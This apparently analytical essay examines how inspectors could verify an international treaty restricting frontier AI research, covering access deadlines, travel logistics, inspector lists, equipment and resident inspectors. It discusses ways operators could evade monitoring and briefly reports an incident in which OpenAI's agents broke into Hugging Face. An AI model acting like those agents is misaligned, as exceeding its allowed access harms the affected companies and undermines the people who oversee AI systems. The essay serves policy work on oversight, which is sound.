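Monitors can't help at a site that nobody knows about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that checks on chip use cannot rule out work in small, secret data centres. Inspectors would have to go to such a site in person and could rely only on the hardware.

These small sites can also be emptied fastest. A thousand chips in Nvidia's large racks weigh about 19 tonnes, so by the Sacramento standard they could be removed within hours. Satellite images are little help at this size, and there are many candidate sites. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that between 1,325 and 30,000 ordinary data centres worldwide are at least as large as a site with 1,000 H100s. They also estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced have no known owner.

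For a suspected site of this size, 24 hours could be too long unless someone watched the exits from the moment the state learned of the request. A site with 100,000 chips is far harder to empty, but its owner would also struggle to keep it secret. Fast travel therefore matters most for sites in between, which are large enough to take days to clear but small enough for satellites to have missed. If satellites can detect sites down to about 10 megawatts, few sites may fall into that range.

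## Which travel arrangements an AI inspectorate could adopt

The most detailed proposals for AI inspections set a deadline for letting inspectors in but include few details on how they would get there. Weapons treaties contain many pages of rules on inspectors' travel, some of which would suit AI sites better than others.

### What the proposals provide

*Article X* belongs to a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that building *superintelligence*, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction if developers used anything like today's methods. The treaty would create an international agency that could carry out challenge inspections on these terms:

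- A majority of the agency's Executive Council must approve the inspection.
- The state where the site stands must give access within 24 hours of the agency's call.
- During those hours, officials from the agency or a member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it.
- Both the inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must approve the inspectors, and the agency works with members to keep lists of them.
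- Each state receives at most 20 challenge inspections a year, unless a majority of the Council changes the limit.

This would be far faster than under the CWC, where the owner of an undeclared site can keep inspectors out for 108 hours after they land. But *Article X* has no rules on inspectors' visas, points of entry, aircraft or equipment. Its only travel provisions are for whistleblowers. Members must offer them asylum, safe-conduct documents and help with secure transit.

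Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, propose a closely related text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft has the same 24 hours, double approval and annual limit, but it requires consensus in an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues say they modelled the procedure on the CWC, but a CWC inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote to stop it. Under that rule, a council of two could block an inspection only if both members agreed.

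Neither version limits how long the Council may deliberate. The 24 hours start with the call for an inspection, so a week of debate would add a week of warning, and the suspected state might be on the Council. Scher and colleagues also include a consultation procedure that gives a suspected state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. They chose five days instead of the CWC's ten because AI develops quickly. A state that used this procedure before requesting an inspection would still give a violator most of a week to prepare.

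Older treaties offer mixed evidence on whether inspectors should come from a rival state or an international body. *Who Watches?*, a paper by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues from a research event in April 2026, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. International institutions ran only 21% of the mechanisms but nine of the 13 that dealt with challenges. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues at the same event, scored the strength of verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The three highest scores went to treaties between Washington and Moscow: START I (59), New START (57) and the INF Treaty (54).

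Wan and colleagues' results suggest that the United States and China could agree on deeper access between themselves than a worldwide treaty would provide, while an international body might be more credible when it investigates a suspected breach. However, the sample of thirteen challenge mechanisms is small, and Wan and colleagues chose the scoring weights themselves.

### Testing the 24-hour rule

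Whether inspectors could use a right of access within 24 hours depends on how long they take to assemble, fly, clear the airport and drive to the site. The following assumptions are illustrative:

- The inspectorate has its headquarters in Vienna, like the IAEA. It has regional bases in Toronto and Tokyo, where the IAEA already has offices.
- Visas and flight clearances are in place. Chartered jets fly non-stop by the shortest route at 800 kilometres an hour.
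- A light team of ten takes off six hours after the call, spends two hours at the airport on arrival and drives 200 kilometres to the site in four hours.
- A heavy team, with freight like that in Cataldo's scenario, takes ten hours to leave, five to clear the airport and ten to drive 500 kilometres.

The light team therefore needs 12 hours plus flight time, and the heavy team needs 25 hours plus flight time. The table gives the total hours from the call to arrival at the site, rounded to the nearest hour.

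| Point of entry | Flight from Vienna | Light team | Heavy team | Flight from nearest regional base | Light team | Heavy team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 9 | 21 | 34 | 1 (Toronto) | 13 | 26 |
| Beijing | 9 | 21 | 34 | 3 (Tokyo) | 15 | 28 |
| Kuala Lumpur | 12 | 24 | 37 | 7 (Tokyo) | 19 | 32 |
| São Paulo | 13 | 25 | 38 | 10 (Toronto) | 22 | 35 |

From Vienna, a light team would reach sites near Washington and Beijing about three hours before the 24-hour deadline. It would barely make the deadline in Malaysia and would miss it in Brazil. Starting from regional bases, it would reach all four sites in time. The heavy team would miss the deadline at every site, even after a one-hour flight from Toronto. Travelling light and landing closer to the site saves 13 hours, compared with three to eight hours for regional bases.

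The deadline for access binds the state rather than the team, which causes two problems. Under the CWC, the deadlines run from the team's landing, but under the AI drafts they run from the call, so inspectors lose time if a visa is missing or an airport closes. If they arrive late, a state that opened its gates on time could claim that it had complied. A state that must give access "within 24 hours" can also make inspectors who arrive after 13 hours wait another 11. A treaty could solve both problems by requiring access as soon as the team arrives, with 24 hours as the limit for any delay by the state.

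The right to watch the exits could matter more than the deadline, because the operator could start moving chips out at once. Embassy staff from another member state could often reach the gates hours before an inspection team landed. The drafts seem to allow this, but they do not require the host to let these officials travel to the site, and diplomats have no training in searching lorries for servers. A treaty would have to name the officials in advance, as it would inspectors.

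### Lists of inspectors

An AI inspectorate could adopt the CWC's system of designating inspectors in advance, including its rules that an inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects and that a state may not object to anyone once an inspection has begun. The AI drafts mention lists of inspectors but have neither rule, so under them an inspected state could perhaps withdraw its approval of half the team during the 24 hours.

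The requirement that both governments approve each inspector needs to change, because each government would refuse some people, and rivals would probably refuse different ones. On the earlier assumption that each inspector spends 20 weeks a year on standby, keeping ten people ready at all times takes 26 inspectors. The table shows how many names the list needs to supply them if the two governments never refuse the same person.

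| Share of the list each government refuses | Share left | Names needed |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | Three-fifths | 44 |
| Two-fifths | One-fifth | 130 |
| Half | None | No list is long enough |

Two regional bases, each with a standby team, would double these numbers. Requiring the requesting state's approval adds little protection, since the agency chooses the team and that state could object to bad choices when the list is drawn up. When the Council orders an inspection based on the agency's own analysis, no state has requested it, so it is unclear whose approval would be needed. Dropping the approval requirement and capping the inspected state's refusals at a fixed share of the list would keep the pool large enough.

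Qualified inspectors are harder to find for software than for hardware. Many data-centre technicians could count racks and read serial numbers, but far fewer people can judge whether a set of logs conceals a training run. Scher and colleagues put the research staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, and note a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work. Many people with the right experience work for a company with a stake in the result of an inspection, or own shares in one.

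In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave six outside evaluators access to its offices and internal tools. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, it generally withholds the design of its models from them because they may also work for other companies. A government would have stronger reasons than Anthropic to worry about an inspector who could later join a foreign competitor. An inspectorate could make its inspectors sell their shares and wait some years before working for an AI company, but it would then have to pay them well. Keeping separate lists of hardware and software inspectors would limit these restrictions to those who see the most sensitive material.

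### Visas and points of entry

An AI inspectorate could adopt standing visas almost unchanged, because a two-year multiple-entry visa works the same way whether its holder is visiting a chemical plant or a data centre. It would help to exempt inspectors from visa bans, which the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues includes among the measures that states should try before they use force against a dangerous AI project. Without an exemption, a government could exclude inspectors as part of its sanctions, as the United States did with Russia's New START inspectors in 2023. The exemption would matter most during a dispute, when inspections are most useful.

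Points of entry need to change more, because the 24-hour rule leaves the light team only about four hours to drive. In the earlier example of a square country with sides of 3,000 kilometres, 25 airports put every site within 12 hours' drive. Putting every site within four hours' drive would take 196 airports, more than any government would staff for inspections that might never happen.

A better rule would let the team's aircraft land at the suitable airfield nearest the site, where border officials would meet it. The call already names the site, so the choice of airfield would reveal nothing more. The state would have at least 15 hours to send its officials if the team flew from Vienna to Beijing or Washington, but only seven if it flew from Toronto to Washington.

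A company from one country may own a data centre in another and rent its chips to customers in a third. *Article X* makes the state where the data centre stands responsible for access. If the agency suspected an American-owned data centre in Malaysia, Malaysia would have to let inspectors in. This is simpler than the CWC's rules for foreign facilities, which divide the duties between the owner's state and the host.

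That is enough for counting chips, but the people running them may be elsewhere. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in third-country data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. Inspectors in one of these countries might find the machines but not the engineers or the records. The customer's home state should therefore have to preserve the records from the moment of the call, wherever the chips are.

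Inspectors have no right to enter a host state that has not joined the agreement. The CWC's rule for facilities in non-member states is worth copying, since it requires the member that controls the facility to do everything necessary to obtain access. Scher and colleagues also propose a presumption against selling AI chips to states outside the agreement, which would reduce the number of such sites.

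### Aircraft

An AI inspectorate could adopt the standing clearance number unchanged, but it doesn't help with countries on the way. The shortest route from Vienna to Beijing crosses Russia, which closed its airspace to EU airlines in 2022. A detour through the Caucasus and Kazakhstan adds about 800 kilometres, or an hour, so the light team would reach a site near Beijing after about 22 hours instead of 21. This would still leave some margin, provided every country on the new route let the aircraft through.

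Transit would be a bigger problem for an AI agreement than for the CWC, which almost every country has joined. An agreement might start with the United States, China and a few others, and the countries between them would have no obligation to let inspectors through. The inspectorate could sign separate overflight agreements with the states on its main routes, whether or not they join the treaty. These agreements would be a small burden on those states, since they would not have to accept inspections themselves. The inspectorate could also make transit easier by using civil charters, which generally need no permission in advance.

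If the United States and China inspected each other directly, they would depend less on other countries. An aircraft can fly from Alaska to the Chinese coast without entering another country's airspace by crossing the Pacific and passing through the Miyako Strait, a wide gap between two groups of Japanese islands.

### Equipment

Hardware inspectors could carry their instruments in hand luggage. They would need a camera, a scanner for serial numbers, a meter that clamps around a power cable, and seals. The seals can be simple, and Harack and colleagues suggest that adhesive glitter and photographs might be enough to identify chips. The glitter dries in a random pattern, so a later photograph would show whether someone had swapped or disturbed a chip.

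Storing equipment at airports helped New START's inspectors, but it would not help an AI inspectorate, whose equipment weighs only a few kilograms. A scanner is of little use, though, without a declared list of serial numbers to compare with. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) rates the feasibility of data-centre hardware inventories as low for now, because no central body has the power to demand them.

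An AI inspectorate could adopt an approved equipment list, but the list would have to specify what each instrument can record as well as what it is. Harack and colleagues think it very unlikely that an inspector using only her eyes and ears would learn highly sensitive information in a data centre. She would see the building's layout, the machines and the cables between them, all of which she is there to inspect. They also advise states to keep military equipment away from AI chips. A device that plugs into a server is more dangerous, since it could copy a model's weights or leave malicious software behind.

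New START's method, in which the inspected side supplies sensitive instruments and the inspectors test them, would suit devices such as computers. The inspected state could provide ten identical computers, and the inspectors could choose one to use and a few others to take apart. This reduces the risk of spying but not the risk that every computer has the same hidden flaw, so the inspectors would need experts able to find it.

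Inspection data can also become more revealing after the inspectors leave, because a government can analyse it again with better AI (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Records of when chips were running might then show how often a laboratory starts new experiments. Daley proposes *filterability*, meaning that the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, but adds that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile government.

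Export controls could also interfere with inspections. A testing computer with advanced chips might need an American licence for every trip to China. American law also treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, a rule that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for restricting AI research. A company could therefore break American law by showing a Chinese inspector the details of its chips, even if the treaty required it to. Member states would need to exempt inspectors and approved equipment from these controls in their own laws before the first inspection, because a licence application could take longer than the 24 hours.

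### Inspectors who live at the site

Resident inspectors need one visa and one flight for a stay of months or years, so travel no longer delays each inspection. Scher and colleagues would require continuous on-site verification at declared clusters of chips, possibly with inspectors present. As a precedent, they cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. They favour people on site partly because chip owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring.

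Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, would go further and place American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs and code, question employees and enter data centres, but not change anything. Choussat and Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, argue that this needs no new technology because companies already record most of what their staff and chips do. An inspector with this access could see a prohibited training run as it happened, instead of arriving after the evidence was gone.

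American AI companies have started a limited version of this with private evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, says visits are not enough because outsiders usually examined a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Such testing could not have caught the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

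The two companies have since carried out their promises to different degrees:

- **Anthropic** announced on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. The announcement, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. According to Clubic, the METR team cannot see customer data or legal advice, but it can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove passages only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts excessive.
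- **OpenAI** signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised.

Anthropic gave resident evaluators access 33 days after promising it, so a willing company can admit residents quickly. The evaluators are a weak precedent for treaty inspectors in other respects, because they assess the risks of a company's models rather than compliance with a legal limit, and they depend on the company's continued consent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still largely control what outsiders see. It also reports that Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, while a group of evaluators has argued that nobody should assess a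 laboratory with which they have other significant business. An inspectorate funded by its member states would avoid that conflict.

Resident inspectors also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, the dispute could make other employees more cautious. Under the whistleblower protections in *Article X*, dismissing an employee for reporting a violation in good faith would be a treaty matter.

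### The case against residents

Cost is a good argument against resident inspectors at small sites but a poor one at large sites. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 17,520 working hours a year, or about ten inspectors working 1,700 hours each. If each inspector costs $250,000 a year, staffing a site costs around $2.6 million a year. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, a site with 100,000 H100s holds $2.5 billion in chips, so the inspectors would cost about 0.1% of the chips' value each year. At a site with 1,000 chips, they would cost about 10%. Covering 1,325 sites, Koopmanschap and Barten's lowest estimate of the number of data centres at least that large, would take almost 14,000 inspectors.

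Harack and colleagues conclude that inspectors could not physically check all the world's AI chips frequently. They propose reserving visits for checking a site's hardware when monitoring starts, checking random samples, and checking again after maintenance or a challenge. Resident inspectors could do this at the largest sites, while small sites would have to rely on remote monitoring and occasional visits.

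Secrecy is a stronger objection. Choussat and Khoja reply that governments can already steal AI companies' secrets through hackers, insiders and bribes, so inspectors would change little. But a government that expects some theft may still refuse to make it easier. Anthropic does not freely share its models' design even with an American nonprofit, which suggests that companies would be reluctant to admit inspectors from a rival state. Wan and colleagues also expect deep access to be harder to justify for AI than for weapons.

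Scher and colleagues propose giving foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and using more automated monitoring. This might make an agreement acceptable to armed forces and intelligence agencies, but it would also give a violator a reason to move prohibited work to those sites.

Inspectors cannot be stationed at an undeclared site. Choussat and Khoja would look for hidden projects by comparing chipmakers' sales records with declared chips and by using satellite images and electricity data. This could reveal that chips were missing, but someone would still have to go to the suspected site. Daley also considers a rapid challenge process essential, because finding a prohibited run after the model is finished and copied gives no warning.

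Residents could shorten that journey if some of them lived in the capital instead of beside a data centre. An office in Beijing could send a team that already had visas and instruments inside the country. If the team took three hours to assemble, four to load and drive, and just under four to fly 3,000 kilometres, it would arrive in about 11 hours, half the time from Vienna. The state might watch the office and notice staff leaving, and it could expel them all in a crisis. An inspectorate would therefore still need visas, clearances and a team abroad, though it would use them less.

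### What governments have taken up

No government has publicly proposed these arrangements in the US-China talks. When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Neither government's text, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mentions inspections.

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This could help inspectors later, but it would not give either country access to the other's models or data centres.

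Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That promise would be especially hard to inspect because it concerns how commanders use AI systems rather than where the chips are. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in the city that the United States opposed global rules that could restrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

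The American accord of September 2026 is a voluntary promise by AI companies to work with independent auditors, and it does not cover states. It could give an inspectorate people who have worked inside AI companies, but it gives foreign inspectors no right to enter. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
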